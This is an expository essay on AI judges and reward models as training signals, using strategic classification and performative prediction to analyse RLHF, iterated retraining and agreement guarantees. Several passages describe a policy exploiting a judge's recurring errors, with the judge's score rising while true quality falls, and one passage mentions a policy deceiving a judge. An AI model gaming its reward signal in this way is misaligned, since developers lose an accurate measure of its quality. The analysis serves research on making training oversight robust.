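# Strategic classification and performative prediction as theories of AI judges used for training

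## AI judges as training signals and what is promised about them

An AI judge is a model that scores or accepts another model's outputs in place of a human. Developers of language models use judges to compare finished models, and also during training, to mark which of a model's answers were good. Training then changes the model so that its answers score higher, and the judge may end up grading a kind of answer that nobody has tested it on. Two bodies of theory describe similar situations. Strategic classification deals with people who adapt to a classifier that decides something about them, and performative prediction deals with models whose use changes the data they predict. Few papers apply either theory directly to AI judges, so much of the connection rests on analogy.

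AI judges matter most for tasks where a program cannot check quality. Programs can often check arithmetic or code, but not whether a letter is tactful. Learning from human or AI feedback is still the predominant method for such tasks, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its price. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. Bias is the bigger worry in training because a model can learn to exploit a recurring error.

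Some judges are general-purpose language models that developers prompt to grade answers, often against a rubric (a list of criteria for the task). Others are reward models, which are trained to give a numerical score. Liu and colleagues use one term for both because either can supply the training signal.

### One round of training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In RLHF, the action is a whole answer to a prompt. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. In board games the rules supply the reward. A language model has no such rules, so developers must build the reward from data, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement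 Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Training began with a language model that had already learned to imitate answers written by people. To collect preferences, OpenAI then had hired labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so human judgement, the standard for measuring AI judges, is itself fairly inconsistent.

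The next step fits the judge to these comparisons. A reward model with parameters φ reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and the fitting procedure adjusts φ until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer:

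P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of second − score of first)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If their scores differ by one, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by two, about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time for labellers whose choices were not used to fit them, compared with 72.4% for the labellers who had supplied the data.

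The policy then generates answers to new prompts, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm makes the policy more likely to give answers that scored well and less likely to give the rest. No human reads the answers at this stage, and φ stays fixed.

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty is a number λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities are from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. For a single answer, the penalty is λ times the natural logarithm of how many times as likely that answer has become, or about 2.3λ for an answer now ten times as likely and 4.6λ for one a hundred times as likely. The penalty is negative for an answer that has become less likely, which raises its score, but the average over everything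 the policy produces is never negative. A large λ keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small one leaves it freer to produce whatever scores highly, including kinds of answers the judge has no examples of. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it did not improve their results.

The penalty is there to limit overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the judge's score while quality by the intended standard falls. Researchers usually study this with a gold reward, a stronger scorer that stands in for human judgement. Liu and colleagues had a large model label the data, fitted smaller judges to its labels, and trained policies against the smaller judges. When the judge gave its score without reasoning first, that score kept rising during training while the gold reward began to fall. This fits Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds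 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version, which Lambert also quotes, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Repeated rounds

An obvious response is to collect new preferences on the new policy's answers and fit the judge again. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could repeat this cycle indefinitely, although most of their comparisons came from models that had not been through reinforcement learning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used this method, calling it "iterated online RLHF", and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to models trained on a static dataset.

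Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the cycle. The policy from the previous round produces pairs of answers, and humans mark the better one in each pair. In the experiments, a large reward model replaced the humans. The developer then fits a new judge and trains the policy against it. The developer can fit the judge to the latest comparisons alone, to all comparisons so far, or to a sample of them, and can continue training the policy from where it stopped or restart from its original starting point. In every case, the new judge has been trained on the kind of answer that the current policy gives, which the old judge had not. But training against the new judge then changes the policy's answers again.

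Companies repeat this kind of training on products in use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model that Meta built for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and September 2025. In each cycle, the team drew on conversations with the current version, had annotators compare possible replies, trained reward models and used them to train the next version. The paper compares the process to climbing a hill of unknown shape, in steps large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting. The team aimed for user engagement rather than correctness, and seven of the eight versions released to the public beat the baseline on engagement in week-long controlled tests. Fresh labels are expensive, however, and the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the repeated procedure effective but costly and slow.

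### A promised rate of agreement with humans

A developer can't learn from this loop how often the judge is right. Researchers in a separate line of work try to provide that rate through human-agreement guarantees. A human-agreement guarantee is a statistical promise that the judge agrees with humans at or above a stated rate on the cases it decides itself. To meet the guarantee, the judge must leave some cases undecided.

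In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), for example, the judge sees a query with two answers and picks one. The user chooses a target rate of agreement with humans, say 85%, and collects a calibration set of a few hundred cases with human verdicts (500 in the main experiments). The method also needs a measure of the judge's confidence in each case. Asking a model how sure it is gives inflated figures, so Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time simulating a different annotator by including sample verdicts from that person, and average the probabilities the judge gives each answer. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

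The procedure then uses the calibration set to choose a confidence threshold, above which the judge's verdict stands. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagreed with humans on the cases above the threshold, and uses that count to estimate the highest plausible value of the true disagreement rate. It keeps the last threshold before this estimate exceeds the limit.

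Suppose the user tolerates 15% disagreement and accepts a 10% risk that the promise fails. If 200 calibration cases lie above a threshold and the judge gets 20 of them wrong, the observed error rate is 10% and the pessimistic estimate is about 13%, so the threshold passes. Two errors in 20 cases is also a 10% rate, but with so few cases the pessimistic estimate is about 24%, so the threshold fails.

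Cases below the threshold go to a stronger and more expensive AI judge with its own threshold. If the strongest judge's confidence is also below its threshold, the system abstains. A user who needs a verdict on every case must send those cases to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a related method for checking factual answers, sends people the cases that remain uncertain after the judge has looked up evidence.

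On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with human verdicts on competing answers, GPT-4 agreed with humans about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, Jung and colleagues' system decided 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the 90% implied by its allowed 10% risk of failure. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the chain, made only 17.5% of the decisions. The promise covers only the cases the system decides, which differ systematically from the rest. In a further test, human annotators agreed less with one another on the cases where the system abstained.

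The proof assumes that the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues relaxed this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The 85% target still held in 91% of runs, though the share of cases decided fell to 55.4%. The method also assumes that the judge disagrees with humans less often as its confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this may not hold in practice, and they train a separate confidence estimator to reduce the problem. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from pairs to a choice among several answers by first narrowing them to a shortlist.

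Training against the judge violates the assumption of resemblance in a different way from testing on new chatbots, which differed from the calibration group but had not been trained to score well with this judge. Training changes a policy to raise its score, and Wolf and colleagues explain that its answers therefore drift away from the data on which the developer fitted the judge. *RLHF Deciphered* adds that a judge fitted to an early model's mostly low-scoring answers can lose its calibration at the high scores that training seeks out. Jung and colleagues did not test a policy trained against their judge, so it is an inference, though a short one, that their guarantee can fail for such a policy. Suppose the judge is confidently wrong about a type of answer that is rare in the calibration set. Those errors hardly affect the error rate, so the threshold passes. If such answers score well,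 training can make them common, and the original error rate no longer describes the judge's performance. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay on leaderboards for search systems, reaches a similar conclusion without considering reinforcement learning: once builders put a judge's signal into their systems, earlier checks against humans go out of date and must be repeated on current systems.

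### Two theories and four views

Strategic classification deals with people who know, or can guess, how a classifier will treat them. If a bank treats the number of credit cards an applicant holds as a sign of reliability, some applicants will open or close cards to change that number. Each applicant weighs the gain from a better decision against the cost of the change, and the problem is which rule the bank should adopt if it expects this. The bank commits to a rule first and the applicants respond, which one standard version describes as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. In training, the judge takes the place of the bank's rule and the policy takes the place of the applicant. The KL penalty then looks rather like the applicant's cost, except that the developer sets it.

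Performative prediction is the theory of how using a model can change the data it later receives, as when a navigation app recommends a quiet road and fills it with traffic. It makes no assumption about anyone's motives. It covers what happens when the modeller keeps retraining on the changed data, including whether the process reaches a stable point where retraining changes nothing. For an AI judge, deployment means using it as the training signal, and the changed data are the answers of the resulting policy. Wolf and colleagues list research on such feedback loops as related to repeated RLHF, but their own study is experimental.

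Four views of how to model a judge under this pressure either draw on these ideas or reject them. The first is that the developer should choose a fixed judge in advance, allowing for the gaming they expect. In the second, the developer retrains the judge on each new policy's outputs until the judge stops changing. In the third, the trained model moves first and the judge responds, rather than the reverse. The fourth is that the judge is an imperfect proxy for what people want, and that strong optimization of any such proxy explains the failures without modeling them as a game.

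## First view: fix the judge in advance and allow for gaming

Students whose parents own many books tend to do well, so a school might count the books at home when it selects applicants. Parents who learn of this can buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from this example and proposes that the school choose its rule by how accurate it will be after parents respond, not by how well it fits past records.

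The argument for fixing the rule in advance and allowing for gaming is that a rule in use meets only inputs from people who have had the chance to respond to it. If the developer can predict those responses, they can work out each rule's errors beforehand and choose the rule with the fewest. Comparing rules on data already collected can lead to a worse choice. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) constructs a case with two classifiers, which we can think of as spam filters. When senders adapt to whichever filter is running, the first errs on 20% of emails and the second on 25%. But on the emails that senders adapted to the first filter, the second would err only 5% of the time. A developer who looked at those emails would switch, and once senders adapted to the second filter, the error rate would rise to 25%. The developer would then see no reason to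 switch back, because the first filter would err on 90% of the new emails.

Firms commonly keep their rules secret and update them now and then. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) object in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that this cycle of updating and gaming is not guaranteed to settle, and that a firm may take years to discover that people gamed a rule.

### The game between Jury and Contestant

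The game of Hardt and colleagues is a Stackelberg game: a leader (Jury) commits first and a follower (Contestant) responds. Jury publishes a classifier f that gives every possible input the label +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant stands for the whole population that f will classify. Contestant knows f and can change an input x into another input, Δ(x), at a cost c(x, Δ(x)). The true label of the original input is h(x). The payoffs are:

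- Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x).
- Contestant: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)).

Buying books does not change what kind of student the applicant is, so Jury aims to give the right verdict on the original x, however Contestant has changed it.

Contestant's best response is the change with the highest payoff after subtracting its cost. Suppose that leaving x alone is free. If f already accepts x, staying earns 1 and no change can earn more. If f rejects x, staying earns −1, while moving to an input y that f accepts earns 1 − c(x, y). Moving pays only if

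1 − c(x, y) > −1, or c(x, y) < 2.

So Contestant finds the input with the lowest cost among those f accepts, and moves there if that cost is below 2. If the cost is exactly 2, moving and staying are equally good, and Contestant stays by convention.

For example, suppose the quality x of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an answer is good if x is at least 0.5. Making an answer look better costs 10 per unit, so Contestant will raise its apparent quality by at most 0.2. If f accepts everything from 0.5 upwards, Contestant raises the answers between 0.3 and 0.5 to an apparent 0.5. f accepts these bad answers and so misclassifies 20% of the total. If f instead accepts only from 0.7 upwards, Contestant raises the answers between 0.5 and 0.7 to an apparent 0.7, and f accepts them. Answers below 0.5 are too far from 0.7 to be worth raising, so f misclassifies none.

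Without gaming, the ranking is reversed. The 0.5 threshold makes no errors, and the 0.7 threshold wrongly rejects 20% of answers. A developer who tested both on answers from before the gaming began would therefore pick the wrong one. The stricter threshold also means that good answers between 0.5 and 0.7 must now be gamed to be accepted, which takes extra effort. And 0.7 is the right threshold only if the developer has estimated the reach of 0.2 correctly.

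### What Jury can compute

The strategic maximum is the highest accuracy any classifier can achieve after Contestant's best response. It is 100% in the example but can be much lower. If a good applicant and a bad one can reach the same inputs at the same costs, no classifier can accept one and reject the other.

How easily Jury can get near this maximum depends on the form of the cost. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it can be written as

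c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

where c₁ depends only on the starting point and c₂ only on the destination, and every starting point has some destination that costs nothing. The simplest case is a price for each state. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the 50 extra books, and a family that gives books away pays nothing. The cost in the threshold example is also separable, with c₁ and c₂ both equal to ten times the quality.

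Separability reduces Jury's problem to choosing one number. An input ends up accepted if its c₁ is within 2 of the lowest c₂ that f accepts, and nothing else about f matters. Jury therefore loses nothing by accepting every input whose c₂ is above some threshold. The algorithm takes a sample of inputs with their true labels, works out which of them would be accepted after gaming at each candidate threshold, and publishes the threshold with the fewest errors.

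The learning theorem guarantees that, with high probability, this classifier's accuracy comes within any chosen margin of the strategic maximum. The number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially as the margin shrinks. For a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, the stated condition requires about 400,000 labelled examples, though worst-case bounds like this usually far exceed what is needed in practice. The result holds for any true classifier h, even one that no fast algorithm could learn, because gaming blurs the fine detail that Jury would otherwise have to reproduce. In a stronger version, Jury can use one sample for many target classifiers, as long as they belong to a class that can be learned from a moderate number of examples.

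There is no such shortcut for costs in general. Hardt and colleagues prove that closely approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if Jury knows everyone's true label and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. The proof translates a logic puzzle into a population where Jury can do better than rejecting everyone only if the puzzle has a solution. When the cost is the smallest of k separable costs, as when a contestant can choose whichever of k ways to cheat has the lowest cost, an extended algorithm works, but its running time grows exponentially with k. The hardness result concerns worst cases and high precision, so it doesn't rule out methods that do fairly well on ordinary problems.

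### Tests on spam and on people

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used 15 of the 60 available features and roughly estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each one. Removing a web address would lose the spammer a lot, because the address is often the point of the message, while adding words would lose them little. They compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary and, in this case, took no account of gaming. To avoid giving their algorithm an unfair advantage, they made the spammers' losses in the test somewhat different from the ones it assumed. The algorithm still did better than the support vector machine once there was even a small amount of gaming.

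*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) reproduced this setting. A classifier that ignored gaming was 81% accurate on untouched reviews but only about 54% accurate once spammers responded. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69%, but its accuracy fell quickly to 50% as the true cost departed from the linear cost it assumed. Levanon and Rosenfeld's method reached about 80%. It predicts how each training example would change in response to the current classifier, adjusts the classifier to be accurate on the changed examples, and repeats. Unlike the earlier algorithm, it could use the correct cost, which was not separable.

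Both studies used a formula to generate the spammers' responses, so their results assume that people respond as the theory predicts. Björkegren and colleagues tested this assumption with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how participants used their phones. They first measured the cost of gaming by paying people to change particular habits. Outgoing calls and texts were cheaper to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple measures such as average call length were cheaper to manipulate than complex ones such as variation in call length. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the app classified as, for instance, high earners.

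Telling some participants how the rule worked reduced predictive performance by 23% on average with standard methods, and by about 8% with a rule that allowed for the measured costs in advance. This is the best evidence here that the approach can work outside a simulation, but it depended on an experiment to measure the costs.

### When the costs are unknown

A developer who can't measure agents' cost functions beforehand may still be able to learn from experience. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017), agents arrive one at a time. In each round the learner publishes a linear classifier, sees the features the agent chooses to show, and then learns the agent's true label. The learner never sees the agent's original features or cost function, and cost functions can differ between agents. In this model, only agents with a bad label change their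 features, since a good spam filter should not depend on honest senders disguising their emails too.

The measure of success is Stackelberg regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss the best single classifier in hindsight would have had if agents had responded to it. Ordinary regret instead evaluates that classifier on the emails agents actually sent. In Chen and colleagues' example with two filters, any learner that does well by one measure does badly by the other.

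Dong and colleagues' algorithm makes small random changes to the classifier and uses the observed loss to estimate which direction lowers it. With d features and n rounds, its Stackelberg regret grows in proportion to √d · n^(3/4) when a constant share of agents are strategic. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee requires an agent's cost of changing its features to grow faster than linearly with the size of the change, as squared distance does. Agents in this model gain from any increase in score, not only from crossing a threshold, which makes the model closer to training against a numerical reward.

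Researchers have also studied how many mistakes a learner must make when it has a finite list of N candidate rules and knows which changes each agent can make. Without gaming, the learner can take a majority vote among the rules that have made no mistakes so far. If one rule on the list is perfect, each wrong vote eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of N. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) show that this method can fail in every round when agents are strategic.

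For example, suppose there are ten rules, each of which accepts a different version of an application, and a qualified applicant who can produce any of the ten versions. Whichever version the applicant submits, nine rules reject it, so the majority vote is to reject. Yet each rule, used alone, would have accepted the applicant, who would have submitted the version that rule accepts. The mistake therefore eliminates none of the rules, and the same thing can happen in the next round.

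If no agent can make more than k different changes, Ahmadi and colleagues' replacement makes on the order of k ln N mistakes. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer than k − 1. Choosing among rules at random can reduce mistakes when there are few rounds. But Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, prove that over many rounds it can't beat the lower limit for deterministic methods by more than a constant factor. When no rule on the list is perfect, their randomized method has a Stackelberg regret of order √(T ln N) over T rounds, which is the best possible rate and the same as without gaming. This method, too, requires knowing which changes are possible. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier result that, without this knowledge, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to N, which for a list of a million rules is about 70,000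 times ln N.

### Why not keep the rule secret?

Hardt and colleagues argue against relying on secrecy to stop agents from gaming a classifier. Information about a classifier can leak, outsiders can often work it out from its decisions, and the law sometimes requires disclosure. But they allow that secrecy may be necessary in some cases.

Keeping a classifier's rule partly secret can lead to more errors than publishing it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study people who learn a hidden rule from the results of others, as when volunteers in Germany pooled their data to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit scorer SCHUFA. The "price of opacity" is the classifier's error when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error when they know the rule. It can be large because people tend to change just enough to pass, so a small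 error in their estimate can affect many of them.

In the threshold example, suppose the true threshold is 0.7 but Contestant believes it is 0.69. Good answers between 0.5 and 0.69 now stop at 0.69, and those between 0.69 and 0.7 don't move at all. The classifier rejects all of them, and its error rises from zero to 20%. If Contestant believes the threshold is 0.71, the error is only 1%. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy lowers the classifier's error.

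Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) reach a similar conclusion for repeated decisions in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* In their model, agents can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students might look at last year's admission cutoffs. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor that can be larger the longer agents remember old rules. If each older rule carries 90% of the weight of the one after it, the factor is on the order of ten.

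Secrecy is probably even less useful for an AI judge used in training. The training algorithm needs a score for every answer, so it receives a very large number of the judge's decisions even if the judge's parameters are secret. This is an inference from how training works, and it applies only to judges that supply the training signal.

### Applying the game to a judge and a policy

Some parts of the game have a clear counterpart in training, and others only a doubtful one.

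| In the game | In training | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Jury | The developer, who chooses the judge's parameters φ | Clear |
| Classifier f | The judge, which stays fixed during training | Clear |
| Contestant | The policy π | Clear |
| Best response | The policy that training actually produces | Doubtful |
| Original input x | An answer from the policy before training | Doubtful |
| Changed input Δ(x) | An answer from the policy after training | Clear |
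| Cost c | The KL penalty, with weight λ | Doubtful |
| True label h(x) | A human verdict on the original answer | Doubtful |

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, apply a Stackelberg game directly to language models. The provider of the reward model moves first and can choose any scores between 0 and a cap B. The policy then maximizes its average score minus the KL penalty. Its exact best response is to multiply the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(score/λ), then rescale the results to add up to 1.

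They give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and λ is 1. If the provider uses these values as scores, the policy gives the neutral reply 23% of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the provider uses scores of 0 and 3 instead, the policy gives the neutral reply 69% of the time, and the average value is 1.69.

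So the provider does better by exaggerating the user's preferences. Wang and colleagues prove that the best scores are B for every answer the user values above a threshold and 0 for every answer below it. This threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy delivers. In the example, with a cap of 3, the threshold is 1.69.

The result resembles the threshold classifiers of Hardt and colleagues but solves a different problem. Their Jury sets a higher bar because contestants can disguise bad inputs. The provider in Wang and colleagues' model exaggerates because the KL penalty holds the policy close to a biased starting point. This model assumes the user's values are known, so a policy can't deceive the judge about them. Only the cap on how far the scores can move the policy accounts for the risk of such deception in practice.

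Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the threshold on two open models, using it to steer the models' choice of words as they wrote, without retraining them. It gave the highest average reward in every setting, as measured by the same reward model that supplied the original scores. GPT-4 judged the answers at least as good as those from the unmodified scores in about 67% of cases. Wang and colleagues leave the use of such scores in training to future work.

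## Second view: retrain the judge until it stops changing

A developer who fixes the rule in advance has to know how people will respond to it. Many developers don't know, so they retrain the model on recent data when its accuracy drops. Björkegren and colleagues objected that this cycle may never settle. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, work out conditions under which it does. They treat retraining as a process that can reach an equilibrium, meaning a model that fits the data produced by its own use better than any other available model would. Retraining on that data then returns the same model.

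Their theory covers more than gaming. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The applicant has not tried to fool anyone, yet the model has changed the outcome it was meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. Saying "I apologize", for example, performs an apology rather than describing one.

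### Stable models and optimal models

The distribution map D takes a model's parameters φ and gives the distribution of data, D(φ), that results once someone deploys that model. For the bank, D(φ) describes the applicants and their repayments under the rule φ. The loss ℓ(z; φ) measures how badly the model does on a single case z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

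PR(φ) = average of ℓ(z; φ) over the cases z in D(φ).

Here φ appears twice, because changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the cases stay the same. The developer usually doesn't know D and can learn about D(φ) only by deploying φ and looking at the cases that come in.

A model is performatively optimal if no available model has a lower performative risk, with each model's risk measured on the data that results from its own use. It is performatively stable if, once it is in use, no available model would do better on the resulting data.

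In Chen and colleagues' example of two spam filters, the stable filter is not the optimal one. The filter with the 25% error rate is stable, since a developer who uses it sees no reason to switch. The one with the 20% error rate is optimal but not stable, because once it is in use, the other filter looks better on the emails that result.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, the developer deploys the model, refits it to the resulting data and sees whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other available model performs on the data that deploying it would produce.

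Retraining is formally called repeated risk minimization. The developer deploys a model φ₀, collects data from D(φ₀), finds the model φ₁ with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys φ₁, and so on. If G(φ) is the model that best fits D(φ), each round replaces φ with G(φ), and a model is stable when G(φ) = φ. The theory assumes that people's responses depend only on the current model, not on earlier ones.

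### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Before each toss, a forecaster sees a signal x, which is +1 or −1, and announces 0.5 + φx as the chance of heads. The true chance is

0.5 + μx + εφx,

where μ is the strength of the signal and ε is the pull of the forecast on the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

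Let μ and ε both be 0.2. After a signal of +1, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2φ, and after a signal of −1, it lands tails with that same probability. A forecaster who starts at φ = 0 always announces 50%, sees heads 70% of the time after a +1 signal, and refits to φ = 0.2. The new forecast of 70% raises the true chance to 74%, so the next fit is 0.24, followed by 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round cuts the distance to 0.25 to a fifth. At φ = 0.25, the forecast after a +1 signal is 75%, which matches the true chance of heads.

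For this coin the performative risk is 0.25 − 2μφ + (1 − 2ε)φ², or 0.25 − 0.4φ + 0.6φ².

| Model | φ | Forecast of heads when x = +1 | True chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution, μ | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable, μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The ordinary solution is the best fit to a coin whose bias doesn't depend on the forecasts. The optimal forecaster has the lowest loss even though its forecasts of the chance of heads are off by almost seven percentage points. Its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. Retraining can't find the optimal forecaster, because each round treats the coin's current behaviour as fixed.

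### Why retraining can converge

The convergence theorem depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The strong convexity γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards as a function of the parameters.

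With ρ = εβ/γ, the theorem states that for any two models φ and φ′,

distance between G(φ) and G(φ′) ≤ ρ × distance between φ and φ′.

If ρ is below 1, exactly one stable model exists, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less.

The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance d apart, so their data differ by at most εd. For each set of data, the average loss plotted against the parameters is a bowl, with the retrained model at the bottom. Switching from one set of data to the other changes the slope at any point by at most βεd. The second bowl's slope is zero at its bottom, so the first bowl's slope there is at most βεd. But the first bowl's slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from its own bottom. The two bottoms are therefore at most βεd/γ apart, which is ρd. (The full proof also covers a bottom at the edge of the permitted range.)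 When ρ is less than 1, retraining brings any two models closer together by at least that factor, and the Banach fixed-point theorem shows that repeated retraining converges to a single model.

For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε, and the distance shrinks by exactly the guaranteed factor of 0.2.

The size of ρ matters most when rounds are slow. Reducing the distance to 1% of its starting value takes at most seven rounds if ρ is 0.5, but can take 44 if ρ is 0.9. Meta's chat team produced 15 versions in about 20 months, and at that pace 44 rounds would take nearly five years.

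The threshold at 1 is sharp. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never settles once any one of the conditions fails. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the same threshold applies if the developer updates the model by a small step each round instead of refitting it completely. They add that a developer can't get below the threshold by measuring the parameters in different units, because doubling the scale halves ε but also changes β and γ, so ρ does not improve.

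A developer can lower ρ by weakening the model's influence on its data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that when this influence is only partial, the factor falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ, where α is zero in the standard setting. A developer could get this effect for a judge by drawing a fixed share α of its training comparisons from an unchanging set, so that the data would move only (1 − α) times as far between rounds. This application to judges is an inference from the theorem. The drawback is that retraining would settle on the judge that best fits the mixture rather than the current policy's answers.

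Everything so far assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, the model ends up near the stable point and keeps moving around it. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reduces this movement by averaging the models from later rounds, once the influence of the starting model has faded. In experiments by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, deploying after every new example generally worked better when the model had little effect on the data, and collecting many examples between deployments worked better when the effect was strong. Deploying a new judge means running a whole round of policy training, so developers have a reason to collect many labels per round even when the judge has little effect on the data.

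*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when the conditions fail, a single stable model may not exist or may be infeasible to compute. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) instead looks for a stable mixture, which chooses at random among several models. No single model does better than the mixture on the pooled data that results from deploying those models.

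### How far a stable model can be from the best one

A stable model would be of little use if it were stable and bad. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies close to every optimal one when the model has little influence on its data:

distance between stable and optimal ≤ 2Lε/γ.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the data, meaning the most the loss on a case can change per unit change in the case.

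Suppose the stable and optimal models are a distance d apart, and we move from the stable model to the optimal one in two steps. The first step changes the parameters but keeps the data as the stable model left them. The stable model is the best fit to those data, so the loss rises by at least γd²/2. The second step shifts the data to those of the optimal model, which can lower the loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so the decrease must be at least as large as the increase. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

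For the coin, if φ can be anything from 0 to 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4. The true distance is 0.083, so the bound is loose, but it shrinks in proportion to ε and correctly reaches zero when the model has no influence.

Perdomo and colleagues see this as a reason to settle for a stable model. Searching directly for the optimal model is harder because the performative risk can be concave instead of convex, even when ρ is below 1. Retraining doesn't require knowing D and, if ε is small, ends up near the optimum.

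### The first view's game as a special case

Strategic classification is performative prediction with a particular distribution map. Each case from D(φ) starts with a person drawn from the original population, with features x and true label y. The person changes x to x′, their best response to the classifier φ, and the resulting case pairs x′ with the original label y.

In the Stackelberg game, the leader wants the classifier with the lowest loss after people have responded. That loss is the performative risk, so the Stackelberg equilibrium is the performative optimum. Under the second view, the developer accepts a stable judge instead of the optimal one sought under the first, and no longer needs a model of anyone's costs, only some assurance that ε is small. Under the theorem's conditions, retraining leads to a classifier whose performative risk exceeds the optimum's by at most 2Lε(L′ +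 Lε)/γ, where L′ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters.

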